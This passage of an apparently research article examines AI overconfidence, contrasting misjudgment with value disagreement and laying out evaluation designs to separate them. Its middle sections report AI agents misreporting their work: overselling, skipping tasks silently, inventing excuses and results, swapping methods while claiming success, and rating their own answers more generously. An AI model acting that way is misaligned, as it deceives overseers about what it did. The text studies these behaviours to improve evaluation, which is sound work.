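In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about AI judges. They had 21 models compare pairs of answers overall and on 87 attributes, such as clarity and level of detail. When two judges picked different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. (This excludes two models that tended to favor an answer because of its position.) For example, the remaining 19 judges split 11 to 8 over which of two home-workout plans was better, but all 19 found the same plan more specific, and all 18 with a consistent view found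 the other more insightful. Cao and colleagues also estimated how much each attribute counted for each judge, and found that the weights differed between judges but stayed stable for the same judge. A small study with seven people also found much more agreement on attributes than on winners.

The two results are more compatible than they seem. Many of the 87 attributes are closer to descriptions than to evaluations, and people can agree that a plan is specific without agreeing that this makes it good. Raters agreed much less on some attributes that require more evaluation, with 64.2% agreement on factual accuracy and 68.4% on the quality of the strategy, where chance would give 50%. "Helpfulness" is broader still, since judging one workout plan more helpful than another involves deciding how much specificity and insight matter. With broad criteria, a disagreement over weights can therefore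 appear as a disagreement over scores. Raters may also pick a favorite first and then score it generously, which would help explain why their own scores so rarely contradict their preferences.

Grading studies suggest that correcting the weights alone may not help much. In *AI-Based Thesis Assessment*, Gursahaney, Idrisov and colleagues (2026) asked 84 thesis supervisors how they would weigh 35 criteria, then put those weights into an AI grading system. The average difference between the AI's marks and the official ones fell only from 11.18% to 10.85%, a change that could easily be due to chance, while pairs of human supervisors differed by 4.44%. Gursahaney and colleagues suggest that the AI and the supervisors interpret the criteria differently. But weights also have little effect when a thesis gets similar scores on every criterion, since a thesis with 80% on each one gets 80% under any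 weighting. The surveyed supervisors also weren't necessarily the ones who had marked the theses.

Comparisons between models can be stable even when individual verdicts depend on how the criteria are weighted. In *BankerToolBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on investment-banking work, tripling the weight of any one category of criteria moved no model by more than one place in the ranking.

### A confidence with no correct frequency

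Suppose an AI judge is 95% sure that A is the better answer about getting to campus, and is equally sure about 100 other pairs with the same passes and fails. Under the first weights, it is right every time and underconfident by 5 percentage points, while under the second it is wrong every time and overconfident by 95 points. Until someone specifies the weights, the judge has no success rate to compare with its confidence, no matter how many pairs are collected.

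Averaging over all the permitted weightings might resolve this, but the result would depend on how likely each weighting is, which the rubric doesn't specify. If every mixture of the two sets were equally likely, A would win half the time and the right confidence in A would be 50%. If weightings that favor A were three times as likely as those that favor B, it would be 75%.

An evaluator can still record a winner for each pair and calculate an overconfidence gap. If both sets of weights are defensible, part of that gap may come from a value disagreement between the judge and whoever recorded the winners.

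Even rough weights make the question answerable. Pan and colleagues tried this with data from HUMAINE, a project in which people chat with two AI models at once, compare them on four criteria and choose an overall winner. The criteria are task performance, communication style, how smoothly the conversation flows, and trust, ethics and safety. A dominant model existed in 78.0% of 30,425 comparisons. Pan and colleagues then required each criterion to have a weight between 0.20 and 0.40. A model ahead on three criteria and behind on one leads by at least 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20, so it wins under any weights in that range.

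This limit decided another 756 comparisons. Among those in which the participant had named a winner, the verdict was wrong 3.9% of the time, compared with 0.9% when one model dominated. Participants agreed with the majority of criteria in 96% of these three-to-one cases, so a judge that was 95% sure would be about right. The majority rule that judges weren't allowed to use on TradeoffBench is a good predictor here, but we know that only because the participants' judgments were collected.

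It also depends on the people and the criteria. On MultiPref, Pan and colleagues estimated each rater's weights from up to four earlier choices and used them to decide new conflicts. The verdicts were wrong in 16 of 106 cases where the rater had a clear preference. A judge 95% sure of these verdicts would be overconfident by about 10 percentage points. For two of the 80 raters, no fixed set of weights could explain even the earlier choices.

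The choice of limits can also depend on values. Pan and colleagues tried another version in which trust, ethics and safety could have a weight of up to 0.55. If a model is ahead on everything else but behind on safety, its smallest possible lead is 0.45 − 0.55 = −0.10, so the rubric no longer supports a verdict in its favor. This change removed 238 of the 756 extra verdicts. This version might appeal more to someone choosing a chatbot for children than to someone choosing one to help with spreadsheets.

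### Whether human preference supplies the weights

One could choose the missing weights to make the scores agree with human preference. *Not All Criteria Matter* does this by estimating them from the user's request and the rubric, so that the answers people prefer score higher. Cao and colleagues kept each judge's attribute comparisons and fitted new weights to reference labels, most of which recorded human or AI preferences. Average agreement with held-out labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and it rose for every judge.

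Once the evaluator has fixed a target like this, they can test confidence in the usual way. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) compares a judge's stated probability that the first of two answers is better with how often that answer won. In cases where the judge gave a probability of at least 80%, its stated probability averaged 88% and the first answer won 76% of the time, an ordinary overconfidence gap of 12 points.

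The reply works, but it means the judge's confidence is now about what certain people prefer, and different people prefer different things. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes the HUMAINE data, which cover 28 models and 23,404 participants in the United States and Britain. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, about twice as much as for ethnic or political groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and tenth among Britons aged 55 and over. A judge could be calibrated for one of these groups and badly overconfident for the other.

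People also disagree within a single pool of raters. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, found that raters diverged on about 39% of MultiPref's pairs. Across MultiPref and a similar collection, more than 75% of disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or an unclear request. The AI judge in the study named a winner about as often when people were divided (73.8% of pairs) as when they had a clear favorite (73.1%). That judge is old by now, and a judge can name a winner without being confident in it.

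Treating one answer as correct when raters disagree can also lead an evaluator to choose the wrong judge. In an experiment on toxic comments, Guerdan and colleagues found that the usual method, which checks judges against a single label per item, selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allows for several reasonable ratings.

Sometimes a rubric's author wants to depart from what people currently prefer. In the thesis study, the AI system's designers gave "academic positioning" 16 percentage points more of the introduction's weight than the supervisors did. Fitting the weights to the supervisors' preferences would remove that emphasis. This would help if the university wanted to predict its supervisors' marks, but it would be a mistake if the university wanted them to start paying more attention to academic positioning.

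## AI research work graded by the people who set the question

A new research question may come with no rubric, answer key or test, because nobody knows yet what a good answer looks like. The best-qualified judges are then people who have spent months on the question. But they have their own ideas about how to answer it, so when they rate an AI agent's research lower than the agent does, it can be hard to tell whether the agent is overconfident or the judges prefer a different approach.

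In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran what they call shadow evaluations. They gave an agent the central question of a paper that was not yet public. The paper's authors then reviewed the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

### Two questions from unpublished papers

Both papers were submissions to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about whether researchers can break a language model's personality down into separate traits and control them by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. The other was about a detector for TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The detector had to raise an alarm when new data made the model less accurate, without reacting to harmless changes in the data.

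An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question. It had five days, later extended to six, and a budget of $3,000 for its own use of the model, with additional money for rented processors. It could also ask for reviews from three outside AI reviewing tools and from a subagent, a separate AI worker that saw only the finished paper and the NeurIPS review form.

The agents did all the engineering themselves. They read the literature, fixed crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. The people who set the question still rejected both papers.

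| Criterion | Personality traits | TabPFN detector |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2 (reject) | 1 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

In the personality study, the agent picked five traits by hand, such as "formal" and "cheerful", and measured them mainly by counting typical words. It had trained the models on text typical of each trait, so the paper's reviewer, David Africa, thought the measure might be circular. In the detector study, the agent tried several signals from inside TabPFN, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

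Both agents dropped their most ambitious ideas within the first day, after weak tests, and never started over. They left more than half of their model budget unspent and exceeded the page limit. When AI reviewers criticized the experiments, the agents mostly narrowed their claims and added caveats. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector study with GPT-5.6 Sol in different software and saw much the same problems, although this agent spent its entire $3,000 in just over two days.

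### The agents expected rejection

The agents did not claim success. None of their own reviews recommended acceptance, and most were "Weak Reject". When the agents submitted their papers at the original deadline, they reported this verdict and listed what they would do with more time.

If success means acceptance, the agents were not overconfident, because their reviews predicted two rejections and the authors rejected both papers. But if "Weak Reject" corresponds to a 3 on the six-point scale, the agents' reviews scored the first paper one point too high and the second two points too high. Kirgis and colleagues consider the self-reviews inflated and suggest that harsher ones might have prompted the agents to change direction. They also acknowledge that two bad papers can't show whether the AI reviewers recognize quality, since a reviewer that rejects everything would have got the same results.

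The agents came closest to overselling in how they used outside reviews. The most lenient review tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited this in their final reports even though the other tools were much more critical.

Before the experiment, Kirgis and colleagues asked collaborators what they expected to find in the logs. Seven expected selective reporting, and four expected an agent to misreport or lie about an experiment. The logs contained no sign that the agents hid or misrepresented experiments to support a better story. The agents started with more attractive claims and dropped them when tests failed. Subagents invented or misrepresented results five times, but the main agent, which had instructions to check their work, caught every case.

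### Reviewers with standards of their own

In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026), the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers they reviewed, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Two members of the team acknowledge that reviewers may prefer their own approach. Both add that they are known for a particular position in the debate over self-improving AI, which could have influenced the study.

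Africa's notes show how an author's aims can influence a review. In a side comment that he said he would leave out of a real review, he wrote that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper". Africa and his coauthors wanted a space of personalities that they could search and use in later training. The agent's instructions called for a method, evidence that the traits were independent, and a test on some other behavior, but did not include that larger aim. An agent that thought it had answered the question could therefore have been right, judged by its instructions, even though its paper fell short of what the author hoped for.

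Independent reviewers would not have removed all such differences. NeurIPS has twice had two committees judge the same papers, and Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of accept-or-reject decisions. But such disagreement probably wouldn't have gotten either of the agents' papers accepted, since breaking the page limit would have been enough for rejection on its own.

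Reviewers can also disagree about whether it is enough to show that an idea fails. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, describe four attempts to have AI systems produce a research paper. Three failed. The fourth produced a paper showing that a plausible way to detect attempts to bypass a model's safety training doesn't work well. Agents4Science, an experimental conference that required AI first authors, accepted the paper. The human reviewer described the contribution as primarily a negative result and scored it a borderline accept. Nguyen's complaint was instead that the agent's experiments did not support its negative conclusion.

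### Three explanations for an inflated self-assessment

In other studies, agents rate their own research more highly than the graders do. An agent may have missed a flaw (epistemic error), may have good reasons to consider it minor (value disagreement), or may have learned in training to present flawed work as successful (misreport). Each explanation predicts different behavior.

| Explanation | In the agent's own report | When someone asks about the flaw | When the same flaw is in another's work |
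|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic error | Doesn't mention the flaw | Lowers its rating if it now understands the flaw | Tends to miss it there too |
| Value disagreement | Mentions it as minor | Keeps its rating and gives reasons | Treats it as minor there too |
| Misreport | Leaves it out or plays it down | Admits it readily | Criticizes it more openly |

One apparent epistemic error comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tests models on its own work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, had GPT-6 Astra run a small experiment on other models. The agent set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Someone who wants to know what the models can do has no reason to accept that conclusion, so a difference in values is an unlikely explanation. The agent probably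 didn't realize that its setup had caused the failures, but it could have written the same report if it had noticed and kept quiet.

At first sight, the shadow evaluations fit the second row better. Africa complained that the personality traits looked hand-picked, and the agent's own final review also called them "hand-picked" and "the friendliest possible case". Nguyen objected to drawing a general conclusion from a few failed signals, and the other agent's review made a similar point. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the AI reviews listed these flaws among many small ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight.

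The way the agents weighed these flaws looks more like poor judgment under a known standard than a value disagreement. They were told to write a paper worthy of a top conference and had the review form, so they were not free to choose a different standard. They also gave no reasons for their weighting. The flaws would matter less under another defensible standard, since a paper that honestly states its limits and comes with code to reproduce every result can be useful even if its findings are modest. Nguyen praised the paper's honesty and still gave it the lowest score.

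Epoch's results also show that whether a model is overconfident depends on the threshold for success. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that the October test gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The two best models met an average of 65% of the requirements that Epoch would apply to an employee, yet Hong and colleagues say that Epoch would have rejected the work on every task or sent it back for revision. A model that claimed to meet 65% of the requirements would have been right, but one that gave each piece of work a 65% chance of acceptance would have been overconfident by 65 percentage points. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) again found that none of the six models tested, including newer ones, met the standard for employees.

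### Work that looks finished

*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 Redwood Research essay by Ryan Greenblatt, is the best-known argument that models misreport their work. It argues that models often oversell their work, play down problems, and stop early while claiming to have finished. Greenblatt calls this "apparent-success-seeking" and suspects it comes mainly from how companies grade hard tasks during training. If a grader can't tell good work from work that only looks good, training rewards both equally. Making work look good is often easier, so the model may learn to do that.

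Greenblatt asked Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a research paper and try further experiments. The model often skipped substantial parts without saying so. On large tasks in general, it tended to skip the harder parts whose completion was not easy to check, then produce a long list of what it had done. When an AI reviewer pointed out missing work, the model would call it a documented limitation, leave it for "future work", or cite a time limit that didn't exist.

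These excuses are hard to defend under any standard, so value disagreement is an unlikely explanation. Greenblatt also found that when a user asked whether the model had completed the full instructions, it typically said at once that it hadn't. We would expect this from misreport, but the question may have prompted the model to check something it had not considered while writing its summary. Greenblatt is unsure how much the model knew at that point and thinks learned habits and motivated reasoning are more likely than a deliberate plan to deceive. If so, misreport and epistemic error may be hard to separate even in principle, because the model may have come to believe its own excuses.

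Misreport can also hide from the usual measures by fooling the grader. Greenblatt found that some runs that cheated achieved less but looked better to AI reviewers. Suppose an agent states 90% confidence, only 50% of its work succeeds by a standard that it shares with the grader, and its polished summaries lead the grader to pass 85%. The split from the first section is then

0.90 − 0.85 = (0.90 − 0.50) + (0.50 − 0.50) + (0.50 − 0.85)

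or 5 points = 40 + 0 − 35. The agent looks almost perfectly calibrated because its overstatement has also inflated the recorded success rate.

The essay relies mostly on one person's experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on unusually long and difficult tasks, and doesn't measure how often the behavior occurs. Some readers replied that people in large organizations also hide mistakes and exaggerate their work, for similar reasons. Others thought some of the failures reflected limited ability as much as dishonesty. Greenblatt expected companies to fix much of the problem and gave a 70% chance that it would be greatly reduced within a year, but was less hopeful about work that even experts find hard to judge.

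More recent models show signs of the same problem. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports, from tests its author calls very tentative, that Claude Fable 5.2 sometimes described its solutions with numbers that differed from those in its code, in ways that changed what the solution did. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether agents could discover a training technique as good as a recent human invention. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human invention's performance gains, and the article's subtitle is "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise".

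Trehan and Chopra report failed attempts that include some of the clearest cases where a difference in standards can't explain the agent's optimism. They list "overexcitement that declares success despite obvious failures" among six recurring problems. A related problem was that agents quietly replaced the idea they were supposed to test. In one project, the agent was supposed to combine a particular planning method with a model that predicts how an environment will change. When training ran into time limits after only 1% of the steps, the agent switched to a simpler, standard method and described it as more efficient and in line with the latest research. The new program might have worked well, but it could not test the original idea.

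People can reasonably disagree about how much evidence a research claim needs, but few would call an experiment a success if it never tested the claim. An agent that does so may have failed to notice the problem, or it may have learned to describe any working program as progress. These systems used models from 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, so newer agents may make such mistakes less often.

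### The same answer from a different author

In Epoch's November test, the models also preferred their own output to better human work. This could reflect favoritism or different standards. In the October test, Claude Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style and still produced a cluttered chart, while a human designer made a clean, simple one. A model that values having all the information in one place might prefer the cluttered chart regardless of who made it. The comparison between coding agents had the same limitation, since each model was rating patches that really were different.

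To separate the two explanations, researchers can keep the work the same and change only its apparent author. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, did this with MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. They showed six open-weight models a question and one of its four possible answers, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. In one condition, the answer appeared in the model's own earlier message, and in the other, the user supplied it. They tested all four answers to each question, so a quarter of the answers were correct in both conditions.

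The researchers measured the model's confidence in three ways: the probability it gave to the word "true" when asked whether the answer was correct, a stated percentage, and a phrase from "very low" to "very high", which they converted to a number. The table shows how much higher the model's confidence was when the answer appeared to be its own.

| Measure of confidence | Average increase (points) | Smallest and largest increase (points) | Average increase in ECE |
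|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" | 16 | 7 to 31 | 0.10 |
| Stated percentage | 18 | 2 to 35 | 0.18 |
| Verbal phrase | 27 | 3 to 46 | 0.26 |

Confidence rose for every model on every measure, but by very different amounts. Llama 3.1 70B's stated percentage rose by less than 2 points, while Qwen3 30B's rose by 35.

A difference in criteria can't produce this result. Whatever rule a model uses to decide that an answer is correct, the same answer to the same question either satisfies it or doesn't. The recorded verdicts are also the same in both conditions. If C is the average confidence and R the recorded success rate, the difference between the two overconfidence gaps is

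(C_own − R) − (C_user − R) = C_own − C_user

The terms for criterion mismatch and grader error are equal in the two conditions and cancel, so the whole difference comes from the self-assessment term. This would be false only if the model applied a more lenient rule to its own answers, a double standard that would be hard to defend for a multiple-choice question.

Some of the increase could be a sensible response to misleading information rather than a sign of vanity. With normal chat prompts, these models answered between 58% and 83% of the questions correctly, so a model has some reason to trust an answer it seems to have chosen. It has no information about how the user arrived at theirs. In this experiment the inference was wrong, because the researchers had supplied all four answers and presented them as the model's own. That part of the increase would be an epistemic error that the experiment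 itself caused.

Training may also account for some of it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that training models to follow instructions raised their average ECE on the same exam by 0.13, before any change to the chat format. They also cite earlier work showing that reward models, which score a model's answers in some kinds of training, give higher scores to confident answers whether or not they are correct. This would encourage misreporting, although it could also change what the model believes. The experiment used models with 4 to 70 billion parameters and exam questions with known answers, so the effect could be much larger or smaller when a leading model judges its own research.

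## How to design an evaluation that separates the two

To separate misjudgment from a difference in standards, an evaluator needs to know what share of the work succeeds by the model's own criterion and what share would pass if the graders applied their own criterion without mistakes. Ordinary evaluations leave out both numbers, but seven designs help to measure or bound them.

| Design | What it can show | Main assumption |
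|---|---|---|
| Ask for two probabilities | Whether the model expects the grader's standard to differ from its own | The model treats them as different questions |
| Show the rubric to some runs | How much of the gap comes from not knowing the rules | The rubric contains the rules graders use |
| Have a second panel apply the model's criterion | The success rate by the model's standard | The criterion is clear enough for other people to apply |
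| Vary the pass mark | Whether confidence follows the criterion | Only the pass mark changes |
| Let graders mark every defensible verdict | How often a verdict could have gone either way | Graders tick a verdict only if they could defend it |
| Correct for known grading errors | The pass rate without those errors | Each item has one right verdict |
| Report bounds | The range of possible self-assessment errors | The stated limits on the unknown numbers are right |

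### Two questions about the same work

A model that gives its report an 80% chance of being "right" may mean right by its own standard or by the grader's. The evaluator can ask separately how likely the report is to meet the criterion the model wrote down at the start and how likely this grader is to pass it. Each answer can then be checked against its own outcome. Asking the usual vague question as well can reveal which standard the model assumes by default.

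A model can state its confidence in the same response as its answer, or in a second call once the answer is final. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) compares the two methods. A second call suits this design better because the evaluator can put each question about the same work to a fresh copy of the model. The evaluator also needs many reports, because models tend to round and a difference of 3 percentage points between the two probabilities might appear only in the averages. In Michael and colleagues' tests, chat models gave a multiple of 5% in 91% of their answers, and reasoning models did so in 61%.

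The main risk is that a model trained on graders' verdicts will predict the grader's verdict both times. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a similar problem using an imaginary AI that guards a diamond. Its owners see only camera footage, which could show the diamond even after a thief has taken it. They train the AI to answer questions about the room, using cases simple enough for people to judge. The AI might learn to answer from its own model of the room (a "direct translator") or to predict what a person would conclude from the footage (a "human simulator"). Both methods give the same answers in the training cases, so training might produce either. If people mislabel some cases, training favors the human simulator, because it reproduces their mistakes.

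An evaluator can test for this with work that meets one criterion and fails the other. Suppose some reports are sound but lack sources, and only the grader requires sources. The model's first probability should be about as high for these reports as for sound reports with sources. If both probabilities are lower for the reports without sources, the model is probably predicting the grader's judgment both times.

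### Showing the rubric to some runs

In a random half of the runs, the evaluator can show the model the rubric after it finishes the work but before it estimates its chance of passing. The work is comparable in both halves, so a difference in the estimates comes from seeing the rubric. In a separate set of runs, the evaluator can show the model the rubric before it starts. Comparing pass rates between this set and the others shows how many runs failed only because the model hadn't been told the rubric.

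Any list of demands might make a model more cautious, as when asking GPT-5.2-Codex to look for bugs lowered its estimates almost equally for good and bad patches. A control condition could therefore use a list of the same length that only restates the model's own criterion. The model should also have to check its work against each item, since the student drivers' ratings changed little when they only read a definition.

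This design fails if graders follow conventions that the rubric leaves out. The model's estimate will stay too high after it reads the rubric, and the evaluator may attribute the error to poor judgment instead of the missing rule.

### A second panel

The most direct way to find out how often work meets the model's criterion is to have people apply it. A second panel can grade each report twice, once by the model's declared criterion and once by the official rubric, without seeing the model's confidence or the original verdicts. Using different graders for the two rounds makes one standard less likely to influence the other.

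If panelists disagree often, the model's criterion may be too vague to test. But they may agree only because they have all reverted to their own standards. The panel also can't tell whether the model used the criterion it declared. Including some work of known quality helps estimate the panel's error rate, as METR tried to do by giving maintainers human-written patches.

### The hundred reports again

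These three designs can recover the split that the first section assumed for its 100 research reports. Suppose the agent declares that a report succeeds if its conclusion is sound, while the official rubric also requires a source for every figure. Suppose also that the second panel applies both criteria without mistakes.

| Second panel's finding | Reports | Passed by the original graders |
|---|---|---|
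| Meets both criteria | 58 | 53 |
| Meets only the agent's criterion | 16 | 2 |
| Meets neither | 26 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 55 |

The evaluator also asks the agent for both probabilities and repeats the second question after showing it the rubric.

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Agent's probability of meeting its own criterion | 80% |
| Agent's probability of an official pass, without the rubric | 76% |
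| Agent's probability of an official pass, with the rubric | 63% |
| Reports that meet the agent's criterion | 74% |
| Reports that meet the official rubric | 58% |
| Reports that officially passed | 55% |

All three terms follow by subtraction:

- Self-assessment: 80 − 74 = 6 points
- Criterion mismatch: 74 − 58 = 16 points
- Grader error: 58 − 55 = 3 points

Unlike the split, the second probability shows how much of the agent's overestimate came from not knowing the rules. Without the rubric, the agent overestimated its official pass rate by 76 − 55 = 21 points. With the rubric, it overestimated by 63 − 55 = 8 points, so 13 of the 21 points came from not knowing the rules. Of the remaining 8 points, 5 came from overrating how well its work met the rubric and 3 from grader error that it did not foresee.

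To see whether the 16 points of mismatch reflect different values, the evaluator shows the agent the rubric from the start and has it write another 100 reports. Suppose 75 of these meet the agent's criterion and 71 meet the rubric. The mismatch is then 4 points, so missing information probably explains most of the original 16. The remaining 4 could reflect a value disagreement, or the agent may have looked for sources and failed to find them.

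With 100 reports, the mismatch of 16 points has a 95% margin of error of about 7 points either way. The self-assessment term of 6 has a margin of about 9, so its true value could easily be zero. The evaluator would need roughly 570 reports to reduce the margin on the mismatch to 3 points. If the panel misjudged 5% of good reports and 5% of bad ones under each criterion, the three terms would be, on average, 8.4, 14.4 and 2.2 instead of 6, 16 and 3. They would still add up to 25, so the evaluator couldn't detect the panel's errors from the total.

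None of this divides the self-assessment term between epistemic error and misreport.

### Moving the pass mark

If a model's confidence is about the criterion in the question, it should fall when the criterion gets stricter. Michael and colleagues built LifeEval to test this. LifeEval gives the model a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model then guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the actual age at death.

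The researchers calculate the actual probability from US Social Security life tables. For each age within the margin, they multiply the chance of living to that age by the chance of then dying at it, and add the results. At the 1-year margin, the eleven models' average confidence exceeded the actual probability by 25 points. At the 20-year margin, the models were underconfident, averaging 80.5% confidence when the actual probability was 92.0%. From the 1-year to the 20-year margin, the actual probability rose by 82 points, but average confidence rose by only 46.

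The question includes the margin, and life tables replace the grader, so neither an unwritten rule nor a mistaken verdict can explain these gaps. Skill also explains little, because the best possible guesses would succeed 56.8% of the time on average and both kinds of model came close to that.

| Average result on LifeEval | Five reasoning models | Six chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 54.2% | 52.8% |
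| Confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| ECE | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Added overconfidence per 10 points of difficulty | 1.7 points | 7.3 points |
| Correlation of confidence with actual probability | 0.94 | 0.48 |

(Difficulty here is 100% minus the best possible success rate. The models date from 2024 and 2025.)

Claude Haiku 3 was the extreme case. Its confidence hardly changed with difficulty, so its overconfidence grew by almost exactly one point for each point of difficulty. It may have been rating whether its guess was sensible instead of whether the guess would fall within the margin, which would be a criterion mismatch even though the question was explicit. Or it may have interpreted the question correctly but been unable to judge how much the margin affected its chance of being right.

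A partial response is even harder to interpret. Michael and colleagues attribute it to confidence that is only loosely related to accuracy, like the unreliable feelings behind Moore and Healy's quiz results. A partial response therefore doesn't show that the model prefers a private criterion or wants to look good.

The same method could work for research reports if graders gave marks out of 100. The evaluator would ask the agent to estimate the probability that its report reaches each of several pass marks.

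| Pass mark | Reports that reach it | Agent A's estimate | Agent B's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 70% | 80% | 85% |
| 70 | 55% | 80% | 70% |
| 80 | 35% | 79% | 55% |

Agent A's estimates don't depend on the pass mark. Agent B's estimates do, but the ones for pass marks of 70 and 80 would be right if each pass mark were 10 points lower. Agent B may overestimate the quality of its reports, or it may mark more generously than the graders do. The table fits both explanations, so a second panel would still be necessary.

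### Letting graders give more than one verdict

When graders find both "pass" and "fail" reasonable, an evaluation can let them mark both. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this situation rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, and propose collecting a "response set" of every verdict a grader considers reasonable.

Suppose 100 people grade one report, and 55 pass it while 45 fail it. Those totals could come from very different opinions.

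| Verdicts the grader considers reasonable | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Only "pass" | 55 | 20 |
| Only "fail" | 45 | 10 |
| Both | 0 | 70 |

If the 70 undecided people in the second group split evenly when forced to choose, that group also produces 55 passes and 45 fails. But 45 people in the first group think that passing the report would be a mistake, compared with only 10 in the second. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices can't recover the response sets when graders have fewer options than there are possible sets, even if nobody makes an error. Adding a third option, "both are reasonable", solves the problem here.

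The response sets give two success rates for calibration. In the second group, 20% of graders think the report must pass, and 90% think it may pass. A model that estimates a 90% chance that a grader will find the report acceptable is right under the looser definition, although only 55% of the forced verdicts are passes. If graders who would fail a report still call a pass reasonable, that also suggests that the model's criterion is defensible and the mismatch is not simply the model's mistake.

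The extra option can reduce the number of ratings needed. In Guerdan and colleagues' simulations, choosing an AI judge with one rating per item and a full set of options worked as well as using three ratings per item with too few options. In the published version of their paper, which covers 11 real rating tasks and nine models, judges chosen by forced-choice ratings performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen by response sets.

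Response sets can still contain errors. A tired grader may tick both boxes to avoid thinking about the report, and another may miss a verdict they would accept on reflection. In the simulations, these errors had surprisingly little effect on which judge looked best but a large effect on estimates of how common a property was. A pass rate is such an estimate, so an overconfidence gap could be sensitive to these errors. Asking graders for a short reason for each verdict they tick might discourage careless answers.

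### Correcting for known grading errors

If graders make mistakes at known rates, the evaluator can estimate the correct pass rate without regrading everything. Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, do this for work with two possible verdicts. Let *s* be the share of reports that deserve to pass, *b* the chance that a grader passes a good report, and *a* the chance that a grader passes a bad one. Good reports contribute *bs* to the recorded pass rate, and bad ones contribute *a*(1 − *s*):

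recorded pass rate = bs + a(1 − s) = a + (b − a)s

Solving for *s* gives

s = (recorded pass rate − a) / (b − a)

In the worked example, the graders passed 53 of the 58 good reports, so *b* is 0.914, and 2 of the 42 bad ones, so *a* is 0.048. The corrected pass rate is (0.55 − 0.048) / (0.914 − 0.048) = 0.58, the same figure the second panel found. An evaluator could estimate *a* and *b* from a smaller sample and use them to correct the pass rate for the remaining reports.

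To correct ECE, the evaluator applies the formula to each bin:

corrected ECE = Σᵢ (nᵢ / N) × |sᵢ − confidenceᵢ|

Here sᵢ is the corrected pass rate in bin *i*. With several graders, Hanada and Futami correct each grader's verdicts separately and take a weighted average.

The formula assumes that a grader's error rates on good work and on bad work don't vary with the model's confidence. This assumption fails if confident models also write polished reports that hide their faults from graders. The correction also amplifies sampling error when *b* − *a* is small. If graders pass 60% of good reports and 30% of bad ones, a sampling error of 1 point in the pass rate becomes 3.3 points after the correction.

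Evaluators who don't know the graders' error rates can sometimes estimate them from how often the graders agree. This works with three graders if their mistakes are independent, or with two if the items also form two groups with different success rates.

But agreement patterns can't show whether graders made mistakes or used different standards. Three graders who never make a mistake could still disagree if two require a source for every figure and the third doesn't. They might all pass 58 of 100 reports, with the lenient grader alone passing another 16 and all three failing the remaining 26. Hanada and Futami assume one correct verdict per report, and their model can fit these results perfectly. In that fit, the two strict graders are always right, and the lenient one wrongly passes 16 of 42 bad reports. The corrected success rate is 58%, so an agent with an average confidence of 80% looks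 overconfident by 22 points.

If a second lenient grader replaces one of the strict graders, the model again fits perfectly, but now the lenient graders count as always right and the strict grader counts as wrongly failing 16 of 74 good reports. The corrected success rate is 74%, and the agent is overconfident by only 6 points, although neither the agent nor the reports have changed. The correction has treated a value disagreement as grader error and resolved it in favor of the majority. Hanada and Futami acknowledge that their method requires disagreement to come from imperfect measurement and not from equally valid labels.

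### Reporting a range

An evaluator who can't measure the success rate by the model's criterion can still limit it. Suppose at most a share *d* of the recorded verdicts would change under that criterion. The self-assessment term C − M then lies between

C − R − d and C − R + d

For the 100 reports, C − R is 25 points. If at most 20 verdicts would change, the agent's misjudgment is between 5 and 45 points. If we also know that the agent's criterion is the looser one, verdicts could only change from fail to pass, and the range narrows to between 5 and 25 points. The true value in the example is 6 points. The same reasoning gave the limits on how much the broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro could explain.

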